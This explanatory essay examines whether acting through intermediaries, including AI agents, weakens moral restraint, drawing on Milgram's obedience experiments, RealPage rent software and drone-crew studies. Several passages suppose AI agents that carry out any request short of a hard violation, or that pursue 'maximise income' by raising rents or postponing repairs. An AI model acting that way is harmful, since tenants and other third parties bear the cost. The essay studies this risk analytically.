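# Moral distance and responsibility when people act through AI

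## What is moral distance, and how could an AI intermediary create it?

Moral distance is any separation between a person and the people their actions affect that may weaken the person's moral concern or restraint. The separation can be physical, as when the victim lives in another country, but it can also come from a wall, a chain of command or a piece of software. In the twentieth century, philosophers and sociologists used the idea to explain how ordinary people take part in harm that they would refuse to do directly, and psychologists have tried to measure it. The idea now also applies to AI agents, which are systems that pursue a task over several steps on a person's behalf. Someone who uses an agent to chase a debt, screen job applicants or set rents need never meet the people affected.

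Whether that weakens restraint is an empirical question, which the word "may" in the definition leaves open. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Moral Distance in AI*, a short glossary entry, describes a physical, psychological or procedural gap between the makers of AI-driven decisions and the people affected by them, and says it often weakens "empathy and accountability". Empathy is something a decision-maker feels, while accountability concerns who must answer for the decision. A person can lose either without losing the other, so each effect needs its own evidence.

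### The forms of distance

Four forms of moral distance matter when someone acts through an intermediary. Spatial distance is how far away the victim is. Perceptual distance depends on whether the person sees or hears the victim. Causal distance arises when another person or a machine performs the act. Epistemic distance is ignorance of what the intermediary will do, and to whom.

These kinds of distance can vary independently. A relative on a video call is far away but visible. A moneylender who watches a hired man beat a debtor has only causal distance from the harm. A manager who signs a stack of dismissal letters without reading them acts personally but without knowing the details. Time and culture also separate people, though handing over a task need not change either. Distance can sometimes be useful. An official who never meets the applicants cannot favour the charming ones, so having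 less sympathy may make the official fairer.

The principal is the person who decides or instructs, and on whose behalf another acts. The executor is the person or machine that carries out the instruction. Economists call the executor the "agent", and their "principal–agent problem" is the trouble that follows when the executor's motives differ from the principal's. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, applies that problem to AI. The worry about moral distance is nearly the reverse. It concerns what the principal will ask for when someone else has to do it, even if the executor does exactly what the principal wants.

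The executor may also lack restraint. Tomašev and colleagues discuss the "zone of indifference", the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without moral scrutiny. They write that safety training and system instructions set the limits of this zone in current AI systems, and that a system carries out any request that doesn't trigger a hard violation. A human employee with a wide zone of indifference poses the same danger, but can reflect on the instructions after work.

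### Four things that "responsibility" can mean

Discussions of delegation use the word "responsibility" loosely, so it helps to distinguish four things. Conduct is what the person does, such as lying, overcharging, hurting someone or holding back. Felt responsibility is how responsible the person reports being for the outcome. Attributed responsibility is how responsible observers judge the person to be, which researchers often measure by blame or punishment. Actual responsibility is whether the person is answerable or blameworthy, whatever anyone feels or says.

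Suppose a woman is selling a car with failing brakes. She would mention the brakes if she sold it face to face. Instead she gives it to a dealer, asks for the best price and hints that the buyer need not hear everything. The dealer keeps quiet and the buyer crashes. Having a go-between made her behave worse. She feels little guilt because the dealer hid the fault, but the buyer's family finds her name on the papers and blames her more than the dealer. Her brother, in the same position, would have hidden the fault even in person, so using a dealer would not change his conduct and would only make him feel better about it. How far either of them is to blame depends on what they knew, intended and could control, not on how guilty they feel or how angry the family is.

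Research on AI has found, or predicted, splits of this kind. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had an AI system narrow people's choices to six, four, two or one option. Those with a single option felt less responsible if a crash occurred, but held the AI and its developer no more responsible than other participants did. They may have been right rather than self-deceived, since someone with only one option has less to answer for. Observers may instead place more responsibility on the human. According to *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), people who judge a mixed team do this because they see the AI as confined to its assigned role.

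Acting through someone else may not reduce a person's actual responsibility at all. Blomberg argues in *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action* that a person can be fully blameworthy for someone else's free act by intentionally creating the conditions that cause it. On that view, the dealer's free choice need not reduce the seller's responsibility. The question is harder when a machine carries out the act. Some philosophers speak of a "responsibility gap", an alleged case in which a machine causes harm and no person is properly responsible for it.

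### Lachs and Bauman

The American philosopher John Lachs examined the morality of acting through others. His *Mediation and psychic distance* (1976) starts with Robinson Crusoe, who built his own house, made his own clothes and had to carry out every decision himself. In modern societies, people rely on others to grow their food, collect their debts and fight their wars. Lachs called this arrangement mediation or, in a phrase that Skowronski's *Mediation* (2022) quotes from a later book, "action on behalf of the other".

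For Lachs, the moral harm of acting through others is that some acts end up without an owner. The person who wanted the act never lived through it and knows it only in words or imagination, while the person who performed it regards it as somebody else's. People of good will can then produce a great deal of cruelty, much of it unintended. Skowronski stresses a different harm, to the actors themselves. People who are links in a long chain find it hard to see their actions as their own, or as meaning much.

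Zygmunt Bauman, a Polish-born sociologist, drew on Lachs in the late 1980s to explain the Holocaust. Most of the officials who took part wrote memoranda, drew up plans and talked on the telephone, and did not shoot anyone. Bauman held that all social organisation blunts moral impulse, partly, in words that Tuleikytė (2016) quotes, by "stretching the distance between action and its consequences". In his view, distance makes scruples easier to overcome, and enough of it stops them from arising, because a clerk preparing a railway timetable sees no moral question in the work. Moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways people switch off self-condemnation for harmful conduct, is different because it involves scruples that have to be overcome.

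The history only partly supports the theory. The mobile killing squads shot their victims at close range, and closeness did not stop them. In Bauman's account, administrators looked for other methods partly because shooting was bad for the killers' morale. This is evidence that closeness affected how the killers felt, but much weaker evidence that it affected whether they would kill. Distance also occurred alongside orders, ideology and propaganda that denied the victims' humanity, and we cannot separate their effects using one historical case. Bauman also cited Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, which did deliberately vary the victim's closeness. *Modernity and the Mechanisms of Moral Neutralisation* criticises his larger thesis about modernity, objecting that he does not sufficiently distinguish civilisation in general, which has always had to suppress instinct, from the bureaucratic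 and technological form it took in modern states.

### A landlord raises the rent

An everyday case is easier to analyze. A landlord wants to raise the rent by 150 dollars a month for a tenant who earns little and already struggles to pay.

When the landlord tells the tenant the sum in person at the tenant's kitchen table, there is no distance of any kind, and the landlord watches the tenant hear it. A letter adds spatial distance, because the landlord can write from anywhere, and perceptual distance, because the landlord does not see the tenant open it. The landlord has still chosen the sum and addressed the letter to the tenant.

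An employee adds causal distance because the landlord no longer deals with the tenant in person. If the landlord orders the employee to raise the rent of flat 4 by 150 dollars, the landlord still knows as much about the act as when doing it personally. An employee can also shorten the distance by reporting that the tenant has just lost a job, or by refusing to carry out the order.

Then the landlord turns to an AI agent and gives it one instruction, "maximise income". This greatly increases the epistemic distance, because the landlord does not know which tenants will pay more, how much, or whether the money will come from higher rents, postponed repairs or leases that the agent declines to renew. No one meets the tenants in person any longer, so the landlord hears of hardship only if someone designed the system to report it. If the agent hands parts of the job to other agents, the landlord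 knows still less. Tomašev and colleagues doubt that a user could reasonably audit the far end of such a chain, and warn of an "accountability vacuum" there.

This last step replaces the employee with a machine and the specified act with a goal. The landlord could also make either change alone, by telling an employee to maximise income or telling an AI agent to add 150 dollars to the rent of flat 4. Any effect might therefore come mostly from the vagueness of the order rather than from the machine. Vagueness does seem to matter. In experiments by Nils Köbis and colleagues, reported in *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, requests for cheating rose when people could get a machine to cheat without telling it what to do.

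Real landlords have used software in a related way. In October 2022, ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported on RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends apartment rents across the United States. Andrew Bowen, a RealPage executive, said that as property managers "very few of us would be willing to actually raise rents double digits" in a single month by hand. Jeffrey Roper, one of the software's main designers, recalled that leasing agents were often peers of the people they rented to. He said there was "way too much empathy going on", and that this was one reason to move pricing off-site.

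Both remarks present moral distance as an advantage of the product. But they are sales talk and recollection, and the software differed from a leasing agent in more than its lack of sympathy. It also used private data about what nearby competitors were charging. In an early test in Houston, staff wanted to discount some townhouses because building work had closed the street behind them. The software recommended higher rents, and the units rented for significantly more than the staff had expected. The staff may simply have misjudged the market, which explains the episode at least as well as sympathy for tenants does.

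### Instructing and approving

Unlike the landlord's AI agent, RealPage's software proposed a rent that a manager could accept or reject. When a person instructs an AI to act, the person chooses before any particular harm has taken shape, and causal and epistemic distance can both be large. When the AI proposes and the person approves, the person can see the particular act and takes the last step, but has handed over the judgment that led to it. *From delegation to moral abdication* (Mühlhoff, 2026) classifies uses of language models by how much judgment the user delegates and, relatedly, how much epistemic control the user keeps. Uses that look alike on the screen can differ considerably on both.

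Human approval closes the moral distance only if the approver examines the recommendation. Former RealPage employees told ProPublica that landlords adopted as many as 90% of the recommendations. That figure alone does little to prove that landlords approved them without scrutiny, because good recommendations should be accepted. Ryan Kimura, a former RealPage executive, said property staff typically pushed back on 10% to 20% of recommendations, and that managers who accepted everything "basically have a blindfold on". Staff at one building near Dallas challenged steep increases, and the landlord raised rents more gradually. Tomašev and colleagues fear the opposite outcome, in which a human keeps nominal authority over a decision but "lacks moral connection to the result". They add that overseers who receive too many requests for approval may stop examining them.

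People who act through an AI might still feel responsible for the outcome. Respondents in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) who had followed an AI model's suggestions on moral questions described the model as a guide and did not feel that they had given up their agency. So a person who approves an AI's proposals could drift towards its choices and still feel that those choices were their own. A person who only sets a goal, however, might feel little connection to the results, even if they had wanted them from the start. Many systems will mix the two arrangements, for instance by acting alone on routine matters and asking for confirmation before doing anything irreversible.

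### What the evidence would have to look like

A fair test would give people the chance to gain by harming someone, with some acting directly, some through another person and some through an AI. The victim, the gain, the information and the available instructions would have to be the same in each case. If AI creates moral distance, more people should choose the harm when acting through the AI than when acting directly. That difference should shrink when people are brought closer to the harm, for example when a landlord has to read the tenant's reply or type in the exact sum. The test needs the human go-between because an AI that increases harm only as much as an employee does is just another intermediary. Feeling less responsible would also be consistent with moral distance, but if people's conduct didn't change, it would show only that they feel better.

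If people behaved the same way when acting themselves and when acting through an AI, that would count against moral distance, provided the study was large enough to detect a difference and the stakes were high enough for anyone to have scruples. A difference that disappeared once the instructions were equally specific would also count against it, because that would suggest the difference came from vague instructions. People might also ask for more through an AI because they expect it to know the market better, or because they think nobody will catch them. Behavior across a population can also change while each person's scruples stay the same. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models people who choose AI agents to act for them, and in that model behavior changes because of altered payoffs and a changing mix of people, without any "within-person erosion of moral preferences".

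Compliance is the explanation most easily mistaken for moral distance. If landlords ask employees and AI agents for the same thing, and only the agents do it every time, tenants are worse off with the agents even though the landlords are no less restrained. Researchers who count only the harm done can't tell whether compliance or distance caused it, so they have to record what principals ask for separately from what executors do.

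## Do people harm more readily when the victim is out of sight or another hand does it?

The obedience experiments that Bauman cited are the best-known test of whether closeness to a victim restrains people. Stanley Milgram, a social psychologist at Yale University, ran 23 versions of the experiment between August 1961 and May 1962. In some he moved the victim closer to the participant, and in one he had somebody else operate the switch.

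### Milgram's procedure

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes the first version, in which forty men from the New Haven area volunteered for what they took to be a study of memory. Each drew lots with a second man, an accountant who was secretly working for Milgram. Both slips said "Teacher", so the volunteer always became the teacher and the accountant the learner. The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room, fixed an electrode to his wrist, and sat the teacher at a panel of thirty switches marked from 15 to 450 volts. The labels rose from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were labeled only XXX. The learner never received a shock, but each teacher got a real 45-volt shock as a sample.

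The teacher tested the learner on word pairs and moved one switch higher after every wrong answer. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts, and after that the teacher heard nothing. The experimenter told teachers to count silence as a wrong answer. If a teacher balked, the experimenter worked through four scripted "prods", starting with "Please continue" and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on". If the teacher still refused after the fourth, the session ended.

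Twenty-six of the forty teachers went all the way to 450 volts, and nobody stopped before 300. Yale psychology students who read a description of the set-up had predicted that about one person in a hundred would reach 450. The men sweated, trembled, stuttered and dug their fingernails into their flesh, and fourteen had fits of nervous laughter, but most still continued to the end.

### Bringing the victim closer

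In Milgram's next version, the teacher could hear the learner cry out through the wall. In the third, the learner sat just behind the teacher, and in the fourth, the teacher had to hold the learner's hand against the shock plate. The counts below come from *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014), which checked them against Milgram's handwritten data sheets.

| What the participant faced | Went to 450 volts |
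|---|---|
| Learner in next room, pounds on wall, no voice | 26 of 40 |
| Learner in next room, voice audible | 25 of 40 |
| Learner in same room | 16 of 40 |
| Participant holds learner's hand to the plate | 12 of 40 |
| Another "teacher" presses the switch | 37 of 40 |
| Other "teachers" urge the participant to obey | 29 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves and can be telephoned | 9 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 |
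| Participant chooses the shock level | 1 of 40 |

Obedience fell from 65% to 30% over the first four rows, but unevenly. Adding the learner's voice reduced the number of obedient teachers by one, while moving the learner into the same room reduced it by another nine. The voice may have added little because teachers could already tell from the pounding that something was wrong. A textbook table, Macmillan's *Results for Some of Milgram's Experimental Conditions*, lists a pilot study in which teachers heard nothing from the next room, and all of them went to the maximum shock.

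The last step, from sitting near the learner to touching him, changed the act as well as the distance, because the teacher now had to use force to hold the man's hand to a plate, which is different from pressing a switch. Milgram also ran his versions one after another, on different men in different months, so something other than the seating could have changed between them.

A later Polish experiment dealt with that last problem. In *Obedience to authority as a function of the physical proximity*, Doliński and Grzyb (2024) randomly assigned 160 people to four arrangements, with the learner and the experimenter each either in the participant's room or outside it. For ethical reasons, they stopped at the tenth switch, 150 volts. *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience*, published by the researchers' own institution, SWPS University, gives the counts. With the learner in the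 room, 57 of 80 people pressed all ten switches, compared with 70 of 80 when the learner was elsewhere. With the experimenter in the room, 69 of 80 did so, compared with 59 of 80 when the experimenter was outside. (The two pairs should add up to the same total but differ by one, so one figure must be slightly off.) Both effects are in the same direction as Milgram's, and random assignment makes it much more convincing that the seating caused them. They are smaller than his, but the experiment also stopped early in the series, before many people would have refused anyway.

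Distance from the experimenter protects the victim. In Milgram's versions, obedience dropped to 9 of 40 participants when the experimenter left and gave the teacher a telephone number. Orders given from far away may be harder to enforce, at least when a human has to carry them out.

Virtual reality let researchers take participants further up the shock scale, since nobody could think that a real person was being hurt. In Slater, Antley and colleagues' *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (2006), participants gave "shocks" to a computer-generated woman. All 11 people who communicated with her only by text gave all twenty shocks, as did 17 of the 23 who saw and heard her. If the condition made no difference, all six people who stopped early would still fall in the larger group by chance about 7.5% of the time. The hidden woman also never protested, so any effect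 could come from her being out of sight, her lack of complaint, or both. The groups differed more clearly on other measures. When she stopped answering near the end, participants who could see her waited a median of 23 seconds before announcing that they would shock her, compared with 7 seconds for those who could not.

### Letting someone else press the switch

The highest obedience rate in the table comes from a version in which the participant read out the word pairs while a second "teacher", an actor, gave the shocks. Only three of forty participants refused to continue to the end.

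An odds ratio shows how large the change was. The odds of obeying are the number who obeyed divided by the number who refused, and the ratio compares those odds in two versions. Against the version with an audible learner and a single teacher, the calculation is:

(37 ÷ 3) ÷ (25 ÷ 15) = 12.3 ÷ 1.67 = 7.4

The odds of complying were about seven times as high when another person pressed the switch. This estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval about 2 to 28) because it depends on just three refusals.

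Some of that increase may have nothing to do with who pressed the switch. The new version also put other "teachers" in the room, one of whom calmly shocked the learner each time. Seeing someone else go along can make obedience look normal, and it can make refusal look pointless because another person is ready to continue. A fairer baseline is the version in which actors posing as fellow teachers urged the participant to obey and he still pressed the switch himself. In that version 29 of 40 participants went to the end, which lowers the odds ratio to (37 ÷ 3) ÷ (29 ÷ 11), or 4.7, with an interval from about 1.2 to 18. By this estimate, the presence of other teachers accounts for perhaps 10 of the 30 percentage points between the single-teacher version and the one in which someone else pressed the switch. This comparison is still imperfect, because urging a participant to give shocks is different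 from giving them for him.

Haslam and colleagues tried to separate such influences by pooling 21 of the versions, leaving out two in which reaching the maximum meant disobeying the experimenter. Of the 740 participants, 323 went to 450 volts. They coded each version for 14 features and found that eight predicted obedience when the rest were held constant. People obeyed less when the learner was nearer or was a friend or relative, and when the experimenter was absent. They obeyed more when their part in the shock was indirect, which made the estimated odds of obedience about nine times as high.

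The full sample of 740 adds less evidence about indirect harm than its size suggests, because only one version was coded as indirect. That was the version in which 37 of 40 men obeyed, so the pooled estimate still rests on the same forty men. Haslam and colleagues also coded that version as having no group pressure to obey, so their model could not adjust for the influence of the obedient actor. The full sample gives good evidence only about features that recur across many versions, such as an experimenter who leaves the room.

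Wesley Kilham and Leon Mann tested the point more directly in Australia in 1974. They adapted Milgram's procedure so that some participants passed on the order to shock and others carried it out. Those who passed it on were more likely to continue to the maximum shock. The study compared two positions in a chain of command, whereas Milgram compared a man acting with others to a man acting alone. Its result supports the view that causal distance makes it easier to take part in harm. But the participants who passed on the order had received it from someone else, and the idea of shocking anyone was not theirs.

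### Ladybugs and a machine in another state

Milgram's teachers were under pressure from an authority, so it is hard to isolate the effect of distance. Abraham Rutchick, a psychologist at California State University, Northridge, wondered whether distance affects decisions about drone strikes and designed an experiment with much less pressure. His team showed students a machine that appeared to carry ladybugs along a conveyor belt and grind them up. The students had to kill at least two, supposedly to test the machine, and could kill up to ten. The machine was fake, and no ladybugs died.

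In a study of 317 students described in Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier*, those who operated a ladybug-killing machine from another room killed more ladybugs than those who sat two feet from it. The remote students saw and heard the machine by video link, and half of them believed it was on the other side of the country. CSUN Today's *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017), a university press release, gives that location as Virginia. The two accounts disagree about whether the other remote students were told the machine was in the same building or elsewhere in California. Believing the machine was in another state did not significantly increase the number of ladybugs killed.

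Putting a continent between people and the victim had no more effect than putting a wall between them. Rutchick and his colleagues concluded that the effect is "driven more by psychological remoteness than spatial distance". Milgram's results fit this fairly well, since his learner was never more than a room away and moving him a few metres still changed what teachers did. If so, an intermediary in the same building as the victim could create as much moral distance as one overseas. However, "psychological remoteness" is a loose explanation, because the term covers whatever remains once physical distance is ruled out. That could include a duller picture, the lack of vibration from the machine, or the sense of being elsewhere.

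Katz, McManus and colleagues (2026), in *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing*, repeated the experiment and tried to find out which of these it was. The main result did not clearly reappear. Students in the room killed an average of 4.37 ladybugs beyond the compulsory two, and remote students killed 4.96, a difference that could be due to chance. The study was large enough to detect a moderate effect but could easily have missed a small one, so it does not rule out an effect of remoteness on killing.

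Remote students reported less negative emotion, averaging 5.06 on a nine-point scale against 5.91 for those beside the machine. They also felt further away from the insects and the machine, and this was the only explanation the results supported. The groups did not differ reliably in how vivid or worthwhile they found the task, or in how far they had attended to the big picture. The earlier experiment had found the reverse pattern, with a significant difference in killing but none in negative emotion. Both effects went in the same direction in the two experiments, but neither experiment found that remoteness reliably changed both conduct and feeling.

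Katz and colleagues also report an indirect path, in which remoteness reduced bad feeling and less bad feeling went with more killing. The second link is weak evidence that feeling less bad led students to kill more. They rated their feelings after they had finished, and a student who hates killing ladybugs will kill fewer and feel worse wherever the machine is.

### Did participants believe in the shocks?

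Milgram's published procedure makes the experiments look more uniform than they were. Haslam and colleagues, citing archival work by Gina Perry and by Stephen Gibson, note that tape recordings show the experimenter often went beyond the four prods and improvised arguments for continuing. If he pressed harder in some versions than in others, his persistence would explain part of the difference in obedience between them. Nobody has shown that he was more persistent whenever the learner was out of sight, but differences as small as 26 against 25 do not support strong conclusions.

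Disbelief is a more serious problem for anyone using Milgram's experiments to study distance. He wrote that nearly all of the first forty men took the situation as real, and on average they rated the pain of the last shocks at 13.4 out of 14. The archive records more sceptics than this suggests, and his own notes indicate that participants found some versions hard to take seriously. It is easier to doubt that a man is being hurt when he is behind a wall than when you are holding his hand. Some teachers may have carried on in the distant versions because they suspected that nobody was being hurt, rather than because distance made them more willing to cause harm.

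Two later studies make it less likely that doubt about the shocks fully explains the decline in Milgram's series. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, report that none of their 80 participants doubted the shocks, and 67 of them still went to the tenth switch. In Slater and colleagues' experiment, all the participants knew the victim was artificial, but seeing her still raised signs of stress such as skin conductance. So visibility can affect people even when their beliefs stay the same, though doubt may still have steepened the decline.

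### Blind obedience or a shared cause

Milgram's own explanation was that people under authority enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's will. In a passage that Blass (1999) quotes in *The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years*, Milgram wrote that such a person "feels no responsibility for the content of the actions" that the authority prescribes. On this account, the obedient teacher feels that the experimenter is responsible instead.

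Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher propose a rival theory, "engaged followership", in which people obey because they identify with the experimenter's scientific purpose and think they are helping with something worthwhile. Haslam and Reicher cite the fourth prod, the only one that is plainly an order. A person in an agentic state should obey it, yet participants nearly always refused at that point. In *Shock Treatment*, Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015) restaged five versions of Milgram's experiment with 14 professional actors who stayed in character and did not know what was coming. Nine of the ten who heard the fourth prod stopped at once. Those who identified more with the experimenter than with the learner gave higher shocks.

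Fourteen actors are weak evidence for a general theory, and participants hear the fourth prod only after resisting the first three. Grzyb and Dolinski add that participants knew they were free to leave, so telling them "you have no other choice" broke a promise as well as giving an order. They defend the idea of the agentic state, and cite an experiment in which people obeyed just as much when the supposed memory test was for commercial marketing as when it was for science, which is hard to reconcile with a theory built on identification with science.

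The proximity series helps to decide between the two theories. Where the learner sat mattered a great deal, which counts against the strong form of Milgram's theory, in which obedient teachers attend only to the experimenter. Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues (2018), in *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*, found further evidence that teachers keep noticing the victim. Their participants stressed the correct answer when reading out the choices, apparently to spare a virtual learner the next shock, and did so more than people who read the same words with no learner present. The researchers call this a refutation of the agentic state. It does refute the claim that obedient people stop noticing the victim, but it doesn't show whether they feel less responsible, because someone can pity the learner and still think that the experimenter will have to answer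 for the shocks.

Milgram asked his original participants to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering between themselves, the experimenter and the learner. Those who had refused to go on held themselves mainly responsible. Grzyb and Dolinski report that those who had obeyed to the end assigned only slightly more responsibility to the experimenter than to themselves, so they did not transfer all of it to him. The men answered afterwards, though, when guilt or self-defence may have changed their view. Later researchers such as Emilie Caspar measured people's sense of authorship during the act itself.

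Two less dramatic explanations, embarrassment and trust in an expert, may explain much of the obedience. Grzyb and Dolinski cite an analysis which found that an average of 55% of participants continued to the end in versions where stopping meant a face-to-face clash with the experimenter, compared with 11% where it did not. Blass showed students a film of an obedient teacher and asked them to rank six reasons for his behaviour. They ranked the experimenter's expertise first and his right to give instructions a very close second. A teacher who believes an expert's assurance that the shocks do no permanent damage has misjudged the harm, but may have as much restraint as anyone else.

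Ties to the victim seem to make people less willing to harm. When the learner was a friend or relative, 3 of 20 teachers went to 450 volts. Grzyb and Dolinski had some participants spend about eight minutes teaching the learner before testing him. Of these, 31 of 40 reached 150 volts, compared with 36 of 40 who had only tested him. The difference was not statistically significant, although the experimenter had to prompt those who had taught him more often. In the Holistic News interview *The Power of Situation, or Why We Yield to Authority*, Grzyb said that a sense of unity between teacher and learner lowered obedience more than anything else his group had tried over nearly a decade, with about 700 participants.

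### Taking orders and giving them

Milgram's teachers took orders, whereas a person using an AI gives them. The experimenter was the principal and the teacher was the executor, so the experiments measured how far executors will obey. The man who read out the words while an actor pressed the switch was an intermediary who neither chose the shocks nor delivered them.

Putting the victim out of sight made it easier for people to go along with harm that somebody else wanted, but gave them little desire to do harm of their own. In one version, the learner was behind the wall and cried out as usual, but the experimenter let the participant choose the level of every shock. One man in forty went to 450 volts. When the learner was at the same distance but the experimenter told participants to keep increasing the shock, 25 went that far. Haslam and colleagues found that whether the experimenter gave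 such an instruction predicted obedience more strongly than any other feature they coded.

Milgram's teachers also had nothing to gain from a higher shock, unlike a landlord who profits from a higher rent. A principal with a motive might respond to distance differently. None of the 23 versions let a participant choose the harm and have another person inflict it. The ladybug experiment came slightly closer to this, because the students decided how many to kill, but they operated the machine themselves and knew what it would do each time.

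## Does remote warfare make killing easier for its operators?

The best-known claim that distance makes killing easy comes from Dave Grossman, a former US Army officer. His 1990s book *On Killing* ranks ways of killing by the killer's distance from the victim. In his ranking, resistance to killing is strongest with bare hands or a knife, weaker with a rifle, and almost absent in a bomber at 20,000 feet. Grossman wrote that he found no one who had refused to kill at the longest range. He also held that cultural, social or mechanical distance can be as effective as physical distance, because each lets killers deny that the victim is human. Campo, a US Air Force officer who studied drone crews, points out that they would come beyond bomber crews on Grossman's scale, which implies that they should feel almost no reluctance to kill.

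The evidence for the close-range end of the scale relies heavily on S. L. A. Marshall, the US Army's chief combat historian in the Second World War, who reported that most infantrymen never fired their weapons in battle. Grossman took this as a sign of an inborn resistance to killing. Historians dispute Marshall's figure because he left no record of the systematic counting it would have required. Soldiers may also hold their fire because they are frightened, have no clear target or don't want to give away their position. Even an accurate figure for infantrymen would not show that reluctance fades with distance. Bombardiers and gunners, at the other end of the scale, work in crews, so they may comply as much because their comrades are present as because their targets are far away.

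Critics of drones made a similar argument. In June 2010 Philip Alston, a United Nations investigator, warned of a "Playstation" mentality when people order killings from far away, according to Reuters' *UN investigator calls for halt to CIA drone killings* (2010). Others then said the same of the crews, who they said saw blips on a screen instead of human beings.

### What a drone crew sees

The Reaper, an armed drone that the American and British air forces fly, needs a pilot, a sensor operator who works the camera, and a mission intelligence coordinator. Lee's *The Distance Paradox* describes British crews who sat in Nevada or Lincolnshire while their aircraft flew over Afghanistan, Iraq or Syria. Lee did 90 interviews in the Royal Air Force's Reaper community between 2016 and 2018, and he sat behind one crew during a strike. The sensor operator guides the missile onto the target after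 launch, which took about half a minute in that strike.

Before a strike, the crew may have watched the target for weeks. One pilot told Lee that they learned when a man ate, when he drove to the mosque and how he played with his children. After the strike the aircraft stays overhead, and the crew sees the family receive the body. Crews of conventional aircraft often can't stay in the air long enough to see this.

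Lee's history of air power shows how far spatial and perceptual distance can come apart.

| Weapon | Distance from the target | What the attacker could see |
|---|---|---|
| Fighter aircraft, 1918 | About 100 yards | Pieces of wood falling off the enemy aircraft |
| Bomber, Second World War | Up to 25,000 feet | A burning city, but no individual people |
| Storm Shadow cruise missile, 2003 | More than 500 km | Nothing of the people it hit |
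| Reaper drone | Thousands of kilometres | The person, the family and the aftermath |

For most of the century, spatial and perceptual distance grew together, so it was easy to treat them as one thing. With the Reaper drone, spatial distance reached its maximum while perceptual distance shrank to roughly what it had been in 1918. Blair, a former Predator pilot, and House, a counsellor to drone crews, conclude that "the operative distance is not physical distance, but cognitive distance" (quoted in Lee). In their view, a crew's attachment to a target depends on how sharp the picture is and how long the crew has been watching.

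Some crew members describe being troubled by remote killing. Wayne Phelps collected their accounts for a book that The Intercept (2021) reviewed. One analyst had watched a man "being a normal dad every day for six months" and found it hard when the time came to strike him. A sensor operator's worst day at work was watching a son pick up the pieces of his father.

Campo's results fit Blair and House's theory less well. In about 2014 he interviewed 111 American pilots and sensor operators who had killed with Predator or Reaper drones. Those who had fired using high-definition video reacted no differently from those who had used the older, coarser picture. Crews who had tracked a target for a long time reacted much like crews who had not, and every interviewee denied having formed a personal connection with a target. So a clearer or longer view does not reliably produce a stronger reaction.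 But all 111 could see the people they killed, so the study could not show what happens when the attacker sees nothing.

### Trauma and shift work

Most research on drone crews has examined whether the work makes them ill. Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms*, surveyed 1,084 US Air Force drone operators, about half of those they approached. Of those surveyed, 47 (4.3%) reported symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The researchers compare this with 10% to 18% of military personnel returning from deployment and about 3.5% of American adults in any one year.

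Operators who had spent more than two years in the post were 2.6 times as likely to meet the criteria as newer ones, and those who worked more than 50 hours a week were 2.4 times as likely as those who worked less. Trouble sleeping was the most common complaint, even among people who were otherwise well. Many crews changed shifts every month or two, so some of these symptoms may come from the shift schedule and have little to do with the war. Lee's interviews also suggest this. Crews were meant to work six days on and three off, but the pattern often slipped, and their partners repeatedly told him, "He's tired all the time."

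Fatigue and killing both seem to contribute to operators' PTSD symptoms. The 2014 survey does not show that long hours matter more than killing, because it did not record what operators had witnessed, and those who work longer also see more of the battlefield. A later Air Force study, *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019), did record this. Of the 715 crew members in the study who had watched at least one traumatic event in real time, 6.15% met the symptom criteria. According to the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2019), the predictors still included working more than 50 hours a week, along with the number of events in which bystanders died and a sense of shared responsibility for a bystander's death.

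Chappelle and colleagues cite a review of medical records that found mental health problems were about as common among drone operators as among pilots of manned aircraft who deployed to the battlefield. Those pilots do similar work at some risk to their lives, so similar rates are hard to reconcile with the idea that distance leaves drone crews unaffected. But medical records miss anyone who hides symptoms, and aircrew who want to keep flying have a reason to hide them.

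Nelson, Wilson and Kurina (2022), in *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators*, used a much larger comparison group, following the records of 678,548 enlisted soldiers from 2012 to 2014, including 2,856 drone operators. Doctors diagnosed PTSD in 3.26% of the operators and 6.87% of the other soldiers. After adjustment for age, time since combat and other differences, the operators' risk was still 34% lower. This is only weak evidence that distance protects people who kill remotely, because Army drones fly lower and over shorter ranges than the Air Force's, and many of their operators watch without firing.

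A small Israeli study, *The contribution of personal and seniority variables*, found no clinical PTSD among drone operators, but operators with more than three years in the job reported more stress than newer ones.

PTSD is an awkward measure of moral restraint because fear for one's own life is a common cause of it, and drone crews in Nevada are safe. Their rates could be low because they are safe or because they don't care about killing, and a count of diagnoses cannot separate the two. Xue, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* that operators suffer mainly from guilt and moral conflict, which standard PTSD diagnoses can miss. This is plausible, but their review needs to be read with care. For example, it gives the rate in Nelson and colleagues' study as 8.2%, but the original figure is 3.26%.

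### Guilt, pride and dead bystanders

Moral injury is the lasting harm that can follow when people do, witness or fail to prevent something that violates their deepest moral beliefs. Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel*, measured it in about 370 people who work with remotely piloted aircraft. Moral injury was most strongly associated with events that involved non-combatants and events for which people felt responsible. The link was strongest for distress about things they had witnessed rather than done. The study used one questionnaire about exposure to disturbing events and another about events that troubled the person's conscience, so some of the association may come from people describing the same event in both. The researchers also note that the worst affected may already have left the job.

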